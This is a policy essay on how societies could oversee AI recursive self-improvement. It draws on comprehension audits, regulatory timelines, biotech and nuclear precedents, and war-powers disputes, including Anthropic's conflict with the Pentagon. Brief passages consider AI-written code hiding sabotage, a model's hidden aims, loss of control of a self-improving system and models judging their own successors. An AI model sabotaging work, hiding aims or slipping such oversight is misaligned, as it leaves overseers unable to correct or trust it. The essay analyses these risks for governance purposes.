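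For every important aspect, at least one person in the room must be able to explain how the system fits together, how the code behaves and why the team made its choices. The auditors expect staff to know the results well, but nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. The company fails if there is a single critical gap in its staff's understanding. It must then stop releasing or internally using anything that depends on the work until its staff can show that they understand it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases.

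A modest number of audits can detect a widespread problem. If a fraction f of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits catch at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If a quarter would fail, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching one. If a tenth would fail, 22 audits have a 90% chance. Random audits are much less likely to catch a single act of sabotage. If one contribution in 100 hides a serious flaw, 22 audits will miss it 80% of the time, and even when an auditor examines that contribution, the team may understand everything about it except the flaw.

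A bigger limitation is that understanding a system doesn't make it safe. A team could explain every line of code and still be training a model far too powerful to control. The exemption for the inner workings of models is reasonable, but any hidden aims a model had would be there. Bodkin and colleagues accept that audits can give early warning and act as a brake but can't guarantee safety. No frontier developer has tried one. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing.

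### How long each process takes

Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express. Training runs can overlap, so a company may complete a new model every month or two even if each large run takes three months or more. Public institutions normally work much more slowly:

| Process | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| New internal model | Anthropic, July to October 2026 | One every month or two |
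| Outside assessment | METR at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Citizens' assembly | France's climate convention | About 9 months |
| Agency ruling | US Food and Drug Administration's target for a standard new drug | 10 months after accepting the application |
| Statute | EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years and 3 months |
| Treaty | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from first American draft to entry into force | About 4½ years |

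Outside assessment was too slow to guide a decision, though it looks fast by comparison. METR published its assessment of the July 15 models on November 5, just over 16 weeks later, and by then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

Governments can act faster when they have laid the groundwork. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators took less than two weeks to write a treaty banning most nuclear tests, after discussing a ban for about five years. In March 2019 the Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash. The agency did not need a new law, because Congress had decades earlier given it the power to ground aircraft.

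### Rules set in advance

The standard reply to the objection about speed is that a public body can take its time writing a standing rule, which somebody else then applies. The rule specifies in advance what is allowed and what happens when a trigger is met. Chan and colleagues recommend this approach because an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so governments would have to prepare measures beforehand and activate them as evidence came in.

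A regulator could instead approve each model separately. This would let it respond to dangers that nobody foresaw, but the work would pile up quickly. If Anthropic's three models had each needed an 11-week assessment, one team would have accumulated 33 weeks of work in about four months. The regulator could hire more teams if it could find enough experts. A standing rule, such as a fixed waiting period, would take little work to administer.

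Standing rules fail in a different way, because the people who write them have to guess what will matter. A legislature could reduce the damage by using several triggers, any one of which is enough, and by having the rule expire unless legislators vote to renew it. It must also decide who bears the burden of proof, which can matter as much as the threshold. METR's 95% confidence interval for Anthropic's speed-up ran from 1.5 to 2.8. On that evidence, a rule that required a regulator to prove a doubling would not have taken effect, but one that applied unless the company proved it was below a doubling would have.

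### From trigger to appeal

Suppose a legislature passes a law requiring outside auditors to carry out 22 comprehension audits every quarter once AI leads more than 40% of a developer's research. If a team fails an audit, the consequences that Bodkin and colleagues propose follow automatically. The percentage, dates and company in this example are invented.

On March 1 the company reports that AI now leads 43% of its research, so the audits begin. On April 12 the auditors summon a team whose agents have rewritten part of the training recipe. At the April 15 meeting, the engineers explain the design well, but none of them can say why the new code throws away 2% of the training examples. The auditors consider this a critical gap, because the missing examples might include some that teach the model to accept correction. They fail the team, and the company has to stop using a new internal model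 trained with the recipe.

The company appeals on April 17, arguing that the code only removes duplicates. The pause continues during the appeal because otherwise the model could finish its work before the ruling. An audit review board, which could be a regulator, studies the recording of the meeting. It does not examine the team again because they have now had time to study. On April 27 the board upholds the failure because the audit tested whether anyone understood the code when the company approved it, and nobody did. Meanwhile, the engineers trace what the code removed and find nothing harmful. The auditors check their explanation on May 4, and the company can use the model again after a 19-day pause.

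The legislature didn't have to meet, and the company got a hearing. But under the proposal, only the team and its managers may appeal. If the auditors had wrongly passed the team, no one outside the company could have challenged the decision, so appeals could only loosen the restrictions. A legislature could correct this by letting whistleblowers or a public advocate appeal against a pass.

### What delegation costs

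In the example, elected representatives chose the 40%, but the model was stopped because the auditors judged an unexplained 2% to be critical. Voters cannot remove those auditors and may never learn what they saw. The board could also weaken the law without amending it, by gradually accepting vaguer answers.

Legislators can keep some control by writing the thresholds and penalties into the law, appointing the review board, and requiring a public vote before anyone relaxes a standard. But they must still rely on experts to apply the law, and those experts are a small group who currently depend on a few companies for access. Bodkin and colleagues admit that this casts doubt on the experts' willingness to report failures, and suggest that someone other than the company should select them.

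### What embedded evaluators can and cannot change

METR's autumn work is the best evidence on whether companies keep their information advantage once outsiders get access. Its staff saw test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power, internal surveys and forecasts, and held about 15 interviews, and what they learned changed their minds. According to thezvi, they had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

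Anthropic still knew more than METR did. It withheld a few items it considered too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. METR also relied heavily on two Anthropic researchers to collect and analyze data. Its view of what might slow progress changed several times as it learned more details, so further data might have changed it again.

The public learned far less than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic's redactions force readers to rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. Anthropic had been less protective of information about the danger from misaligned agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined that danger inside four companies, and redactions hardly affected its conclusions. Developers seem to guard information about the speed of research most closely,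 and a decision on RSI depends on that information.

NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show others how to go faster. The second is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator that can keep secrets. thezvi wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which is about 100 pages long. A law could go further and give the regulator every such assessment unredacted, and the right to ask for any information the evaluators did not get.

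## How societies decided about earlier dangerous research

Scientists and governments have often had to decide whether to restrict research before anyone knew how dangerous it was. Four cases since 1945 resemble recursive self-improvement (RSI) closely enough to be useful: nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA, editing human embryos, and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. The people and bodies that decided ranged from a few biologists to the United Nations. One decision broke down within three years, and others have lasted half a century.

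### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one species into another and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a harmless gut bacterium might acquire genes from a tumor virus and escape from the laboratory. In April 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg met seven colleagues at MIT, and in July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until a conference could assess them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments that used animal tumor viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that many scientists protested but everyone complied, and calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science.

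The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the hazard of each experiment. These included sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976 and made them a condition of its grants. Congress debated several bills but never passed one, so the guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money.

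People who lived near the laboratories had no part in the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues recall in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* that the meeting was planned for "involved scientists". Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a special laboratory for the research, held its own hearings in the summer of 1976. Mayor Alfred Vellucci tells Harvard's scientists in the transcript of MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976) to "refrain from using the alphabet", because most people in the room are laypeople. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council then voted 5–4 to halt the riskier classes of experiment for three months.

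The council also asked for a review board. In a letter (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager rejected a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens because he expected it to set people against one another. He appointed a panel of residents instead. The council extended the halt by four months while the panel worked, according to The Harvard Crimson. The panel recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with some additions, and in February 1977 the council agreed unanimously. The Harvard Crimson reported that even Vellucci, who had fought for a ban, voted in favor.

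Both decisions lasted. Cambridge Day credits the debate with leading to the biotechnology boom in the city's Kendall Square, though MIT's proximity surely helped. NIH still uses its guidelines. It did not propose replacing them with a broader biosafety policy until August 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*.

### Editing human embryos

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so any resulting children can pass the change on to their descendants. In December 2015 the scientific academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on it in Washington. The organizers' statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), called it irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application".

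The second condition went much further than Asilomar because it gave people outside science a kind of veto. The organizers did not specify whose society had to agree, how much agreement amounted to consensus, or who would measure it. The "strong public buy-in" that campaigners now want before anyone builds superintelligence is undefined in the same way. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Human gene editing is a social and political matter* points out that the academies convened scientists, academics and ethicists, while the public whose consent they required was largely absent.

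Nobody was responsible for enforcing the statement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, and some had urged him not to go ahead, but none warned the public. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and in 2021 China made it a crime to implant an edited embryo.

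Later statements weakened the consensus condition. A second summit met in Hong Kong days after He Jiankui's announcement. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) recalled the 2015 position and condemned the births, but also said it was time to define a responsible route to clinical trials. In 2020 an international commission recommended that each country hold an extensive "societal dialogue" before deciding whether to permit the technique. A government could follow that recommendation and still do what it had already planned, without waiting for consensus. National laws are now the main prohibition on the practice, and more than 70 countries had banned it by 2020.

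### Making pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. This was gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities in order to study them. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* reports that flu researchers voluntarily stopped such work for about a year, until January 2013. Meanwhile a federal advisory board first wanted the papers published with details removed, then voted to publish them in full. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that senior NIH officials, whose agency had paid for the research, argued for publication at the board's meeting. They had the same kind of conflict of interest as a developer that judges its own models.

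The U.S. government acted after a series of accidents that did not involve gain-of-function experiments. In the summer of 2014, dozens of employees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have come into contact with live anthrax, the agency shipped a dangerous flu virus by mistake, and six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured NIH storeroom. In October, the U.S. Government (2014) paused new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more transmissible in mammals. It encouraged other researchers to stop voluntarily. It planned to consult scientists and adopt a permanent policy within a year, but doing so took more than three.

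The policy that ended the pause in December 2017 sent risky proposals to a committee of anonymous members in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that HHS was the only department to set up such a process. By HHS's own account, the committee reviewed only four projects, approving two with changes and rejecting the dangerous parts of the other two. It was also unclear which research the pause covered, even in the most controversial case, which became notorious after COVID-19. Critics argue that the pause should have covered NIH-funded coronavirus research involving the Wuhan Institute of Virology, while others dispute that it was gain-of-function research.

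President Trump ordered a stricter policy on high-risk life sciences research in May 2025. It was due that September but appeared ten months later, although a former NIH contractor who had reviewed drafts told Reason (2025) that the White House had no practical reason to miss the deadline. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. A single independent body reviews borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Scientists who accidentally produce a prohibited result must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

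*New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) explains that earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens, while the new policy depends on the possible consequences of an experiment. Judging consequences covers more, including risks nobody foresaw when the list was written, but a list is easier to apply and leaves less room for disagreement. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control, thinks officials could implement the policy too permissively or too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*.

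In late November 2026, research that NIH had flagged was still on hold because NIH had not finished its rules. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such research, including privately funded work, would take a new law, which Congress has not passed in the twelve years since the first pause.

### Nuclear weapons

In March 1946 a committee advising the US State Department concluded that inspections alone would not stop countries from building atomic bombs. The committee proposed that an international authority control all the world's uranium and thorium, from the mine onwards, as Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) recounts. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were in place. In June the financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of the plan to the United Nations and added that no country should be able to veto the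 punishment of a violator.

The Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and abandon its own program while the United States still had bombs. It wanted the Americans to disarm first. Talks continued without result until the first Soviet test in August 1949, and the UN commission responsible closed in 1952. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of this period, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) find that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that the support can be "tenuous and cynical". This is a reason to treat Xi's call to keep AI under human control with caution.

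The measures that eventually worked were more modest and took longer. Governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in March 1970, almost 24 years after Baruch's speech. Under the treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Inspectors compare each country's records with what they can weigh, sample and film, and try to detect whether enough material for one bomb, about 8 kilograms of plutonium, is missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had run a secret program alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the agency adopted a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but only in countries that accept it.

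In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the mid-1970s. About nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, North Korea left it, and the original five nuclear powers still have their weapons. The treaty doesn't fully explain why so few countries have the bomb, because American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build one.

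*Cold War to Code War*, a paper from ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on AI, attributes the Baruch Plan's failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty. That reluctance contributed, but so did the order of the plan's steps. The plan asked the Soviet Union, which was behind, to stop first and trust the United States to disarm later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, offered every party something from the start. If the United States proposed freezing AI while it was ahead, China could reject the proposal for the same reason the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan.

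### The case for leaving it to scientists

Many biologists would instead conclude from this history that scientists regulated themselves well and politicians made things worse. The people at Asilomar understood the experiments, so they could write rules that matched the hazards, and NIH began relaxing those rules within a few years as evidence accumulated. By 1982 diabetics could buy human insulin made by bacteria, and nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA.

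Pathogen researchers have had a much harder time. One scientist told Undark about applying in February 2022 for funding to study mutations in a weakened COVID-19 virus. The HHS committee gave no template for the documents it wanted, and it rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the delay meant the results might no longer be useful. After the 2014 pause, a virologist at Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory's work on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the 2026 policy will make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

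These drawbacks are real, but it is less clear how much society lost. *High Risk Research* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found no broad agreement on how far the riskiest gain-of-function research has directly led to vaccines or treatments. It did find broad consensus that the research carries safety and security risks. Much of the delay came from vague definitions and a secretive process, which a better-designed public body could avoid. The Cambridge panel finished in about half a year, and its laypeople reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts.

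Asilomar's good record is also weaker evidence for self-regulation than it seems. The dangers of recombinant DNA turned out to be smaller than people had feared, so nobody knows whether the rules would have contained a serious one. Scientists' compliance soon depended on more than goodwill, because NIH could withdraw their funding. The organizers of the summit on germline editing had no such power, and one researcher ignored the rest of the field.

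### Which conditions RSI meets

Four features might explain why some of these restrictions held better than others:

| Case | Materials inspectors can find | Few actors | Weak commercial pressure | Clear forbidden act | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the seven months it lasted |
| Germline editing, 2015 condition | No | No | Mostly | Yes | One scientist broke it within three years |
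| US pathogen research rules | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly, with constant disputes over scope |
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Governments never adopted it |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | Yes | No, companies sell reactors | Yes | Mostly |
| RSI at the end of 2026 | Partly | Yes, for now | No | Not yet | |

These cases are too few to show which feature matters most. None of the four was enough by itself, and the Baruch Plan failed even with all of them. But a clearly defined forbidden act seems to help a great deal. Pathogen research had little commercial pressure and few actors; one virologist estimated in Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide do the riskiest work. Yet Americans have argued since 2014 about which experiments the rules cover. By contrast, when He Jiankui implanted edited embryos, everyone could see that he had done something forbidden.

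Recursive self-improvement best meets the condition that few actors can do the research, because only a handful of companies can train frontier models. That may change as training methods become more efficient.

AI development only partly meets the condition of visible materials. Scher and colleagues propose locating existing AI chips and bringing them under monitoring in stages, much as inspectors account for uranium. But inspectors can measure whether uranium is enriched to about 5%, as for most power reactors, or about 90%, as for bombs, and they have no comparable way to measure what an AI chip is doing.

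Commercial pressure is the biggest difference between RSI and the earlier cases in which restrictions held. Most of the biologists who agreed in 1974 to stop certain recombinant DNA experiments worked at universities and had nothing to sell. Genentech, the first company built on the technology, opened two years later. Berg wrote in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar would be harder to repeat because so many scientists now worked for companies with commercial interests to protect. AI developers already cite their rivals as a reason not to stop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked despite a large nuclear industry, but it let companies keep selling reactors and forbade only weapons. A comparable rule for AI would let developers sell their existing models and restrict only how they make new ones.

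Legislators could do the most about the lack of a clearly defined act to forbid. A ban on "recursive self-improvement" would invite the same disputes as a ban on "dangerous gain-of-function research", because self-improvement also comes in degrees. A ban on training runs above a fixed size would be much clearer, and so would a 90-day waiting period if the law defined capability research well. The 2026 pathogen policy requires researchers to stop and report when their work unintentionally produces a forbidden result. This rule is worth copying, and could apply to a developer whose model unexpectedly proved able to run a research project by itself.

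Even with a clear rule, AI self-improvement would leave less room for failure than most of these precedents did. He Jiankui's experiment damaged his patients' trust and perhaps the health of a few children, but China still had time to prosecute him and change its law. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survived the discovery of Iraq's secret program, and inspectors gained wider powers six years later. If a developer broke a rule on recursive self-improvement and lost control of the resulting system, governments might not have that long to improve the rule.

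## Comparison with decisions about war

Like recursive self-improvement (RSI), war can kill people who had no part in the decision to start it, and most countries already have rules about who may make that decision. The comparison raises two separate questions. The first is who may authorize something as dangerous as starting a war or RSI. The second is whether officials or companies should set the limits on how armed forces use AI. Someone could want Congress to vote on every war, for example, and still think that generals should choose their own software.

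### Who may authorize a war

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war and makes the president commander in chief. Congress last declared war in 1942. It has sometimes authorized force by ordinary law since then, as it did before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but presidents have often fought without seeking its approval. Congress tried to stop this with the War Powers Resolution, which it passed over President Nixon's veto in 1973. It requires the president to notify Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. CBS News' *As Iran war nears key 60-day deadline, Congress and Trump face choices* explains that the president may take another 30 days to withdraw forces safely, but not to continue an offensive.

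A US president may fight for 60 days before needing permission from Congress, whereas under the waiting period Amodei wants for new models, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days and could then go ahead without permission. Giving developers the president's 60 days of freedom for recursive self-improvement would be a mistake, because a company could complete one or two generations of models before any legislature had to vote.

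Some parliaments have more control over war than Congress does. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the Bundestag must approve armed missions abroad. In an emergency the government may act first, but it must bring the troops home if the Bundestag then refuses. The French government must inform parliament within three days of sending troops and needs its approval to keep them there longer than four months. Britain has only a custom of consulting Parliament, and prime ministers apply it unevenly. In 2013 David Cameron dropped his plan to strike Syria after losing a vote by 285 to 272, but in 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes there without a vote.

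The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. It is the only one of these rules that protects people in the country under attack, who have no vote in the attacker's legislature. But five countries, including the United States and China, can veto any Security Council resolution against themselves. Technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, calls international law "fake" because nobody can enforce it. That is close to the truth for those five countries but too strong as a general claim, since most governments do not invade their neighbors and those that do usually offer a legal excuse.

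### The war on Iran

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Trump had not asked Congress for a vote. According to Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that Israel was about to strike and that Iran would then have attacked Americans. That reasoning stretches the UN Charter's self-defense exception a long way, because Iran would have been responding to a strike by an American ally.

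Within a week, both chambers of Congress had voted down resolutions that would have required Trump to get approval for further action. The House vote was 212 to 219, according to KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). Sen. Kevin Cramer, a Republican, defended acting without a vote by citing the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

The 60 days ran out on May 1. The Standard's *Congress backed an Iran war powers resolution. Now what?* reports that Trump declared that a ceasefire had "terminated" the hostilities, although attacks and a blockade of Iranian ports continued. In June both chambers directed him to withdraw, the first time since 1973 that both had passed such a resolution. Because it was a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president to sign or veto, opponents said it had no legal force. Its sponsor disagreed,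 and the war continued.

In July a binding resolution failed in the Senate by 47 votes to 49. Thom Tillis, a Republican who opposed it, had argued that the law does not allow a president to fight beyond 60 days without approval. According to IBTimes UK's *The Clock Is Ticking*, he explained that the 60 days had only just begun, because he dated the war from July 10, when he first heard someone in the administration call it a war. Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval* reports that by late September the Senate had voted on 14 war powers resolutions and the House on six.

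If a binding resolution had passed, Trump could have vetoed it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The Constitution's framers expected a president to need a majority of Congress to start a war, but a president who starts one alone can continue it with the support of just over a third of one chamber (34 senators or 146 representatives if every member votes).

Courts usually dismiss lawsuits over war powers, either because judges think the elected branches should settle the dispute or because the plaintiffs cannot show that the government's action directly injured them. The National Iranian American Council sued anyway in September, and on December 4 it asked for a quick ruling. By then the war had killed more than 3,400 people in Iran and at least 23 American troops, according to Common Dreams.

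### Whether legislatures change when states fight

Research on other wars suggests that legislative control can be more effective than it was in the case of Iran. In *While Dangers Gather* (2007), the political scientists William Howell and Jon Pevehouse found that American presidents since 1945 started fewer large military operations when the opposing party was stronger in Congress. They found no such pattern for small operations. In *After the Rubicon* (2010), Douglas Kriner found that hearings and votes against a war tended to shorten it even when they had no legal force, partly because they changed public opinion.

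The European evidence is mixed. In *Bringing Democracy Back In* (2015), Sandra Dieterich, Hartwig Hummel and Stefan Marschall found that countries whose parliaments had strong war powers were less involved in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But in *Is There a Parliamentary Peace?* (2018), Wolfgang Wagner compared interventions from Kosovo to the campaign against Islamic State, and Iraq looked like an exception. Such studies may also miss some of a parliament's influence, because a government that expects to lose a vote may never propose the war.

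The American findings suggest that political opposition restrains presidents more than the wording of the law does. A law requiring Congress to approve RSI might therefore restrain very little if the same party controlled Congress and the White House and both wanted to beat China.

### One person and the nuclear arsenal

In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike. Presidents would normally consult their advisers, but they need nobody's consent, and Congress has no vote. Two officers must act together to launch a land-based missile, but no similar rule applies to the president's order. Officers confirm that the order really comes from the president and then carry it out. They have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but would have only minutes to judge whether it was illegal.

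The usual justification for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is speed. Russian missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, which might leave a president ten minutes to respond. That is a reason to let one person order retaliation, but not a first strike, since no missiles would be on their way. Since 2016, Sen. Ed Markey and Rep. Ted Lieu have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before any first strike, but Congress has never passed their bill.

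Starting full recursive self-improvement (RSI) is more like launching a first nuclear strike than retaliating against one. A developer may fear that a rival is about to start, but AI rivals gain on each other over weeks or months, which leaves time for a vote. Stopping a dangerous system could be far more urgent. It therefore makes sense to let one official, or even one engineer, halt a training run. It also makes sense to require many people's agreement before a company starts full RSI, rather than copy the nuclear system, which lets one person order a strike.

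### Anthropic against the Pentagon

The argument over who controls military AI reached a crisis in early 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out the facts in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

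In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". He argued that current models were too unreliable for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement, though he thought such weapons might one day be vital. He also complained that surveillance law had fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

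Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth answered that the department had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security while also treating Claude as essential to it. A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

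Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, gave the best argument for the Pentagon's position, in a post that Stratechery quotes. Even a simple restriction needs interpreting. Somebody has to decide what counts as "autonomous", or whether protecting a ship during an attack is "defensive", and under Anthropic's terms a company would have a say in those decisions. Luckey thinks leaders whom voters can remove should make them. There is some evidence for his worry, since a Pentagon official testified that Anthropic had suggested the department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its restrictions.

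But the company had less power than the word "veto" implies. The court found that Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had it. Its restrictions were promises in a contract. Wiblin (2026) writes that public opinion was on Anthropic's side, citing a poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support letting AI companies restrict military use as letting the military use the companies' tools however it wants.

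Two courts reached opposite results. In August the California judge ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and misused a law meant for saboteurs. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label 2–1 under a different law. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that the label depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear a refusal in the middle of an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

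Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposes the request, but Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The dispute gives both sides of the RSI debate reason to worry. The California judge found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic, and opponents of licensing fear a president would use the power to block a training run in the same way. But Anthropic got a hearing and won in one court, while the people bombed in Iran have had no court ruling. Courts are much more willing to protect a company from the government than to judge whether a war is legal.

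### What human control means in practice

On the day Trump banned Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* reports that OpenAI's contract allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The limit therefore depends partly on the Pentagon's own policy. Its directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack, and a defense secretary can change it without asking Congress.

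The Pentagon said publicly that it did not intend to remove people from targeting decisions, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a god complex* (2026). The war on Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's deadline, showed that such an assurance may mean little. The US military used Maven, an AI system made by the software company Palantir, to help find and select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

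A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 20 officers had shared the work without a break, each could have spent about 29 minutes on a target. They may have had longer, because planners probably chose many of the targets before the war. Still, at that pace an officer may not have time to find out that a building is now a school before approving a strike on it.

Nobody has established how much AI contributed to the deaths in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, warnings that were ignored and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. The Next Web (2026) reported that Amodei said in June that a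 person makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played. Neither of Anthropic's two restrictions would have prevented the strike if a person approved it.

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, worry that AI could influence the decision to go to war, either by giving leaders predictions about an enemy or through automatic defenses that start a conflict before anyone has decided to fight. People tend to trust computer output, and leaders may be glad to shift some of the blame onto a machine. The same could happen in a company that uses its best model to judge whether training the next one is safe.

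In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The unwritten understanding that Bessent reported after the Shenzhen talks extends this to all military decisions made with AI. These promises are worth having, but they require only that a person decide. American nuclear policy already meets that requirement, since the president alone can order a launch. For both nuclear weapons and RSI, it also matters who decides, how long they have, and whether anyone can overrule them.

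### Whether the government's argument extends to RSI

When Hegseth announced the ban, he said that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. The administration he serves in lets the same executives decide whether Claude may build its successor. Whether these positions are consistent depends on why elected leaders should control the military.

One answer is that the armed forces belong to the state. They kill in the public's name and with its money, so the public's representatives must direct them. Research is different, because in a free country people may invent things without permission unless a law forbids it. On this view, it is consistent to let officials decide how soldiers use AI and let companies decide how to develop it. Some libertarians reach a similar position because they distrust government. The magazine Reason supports Anthropic's refusal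 and opposes government control of AI, because in both cases the danger is a state with too much power.

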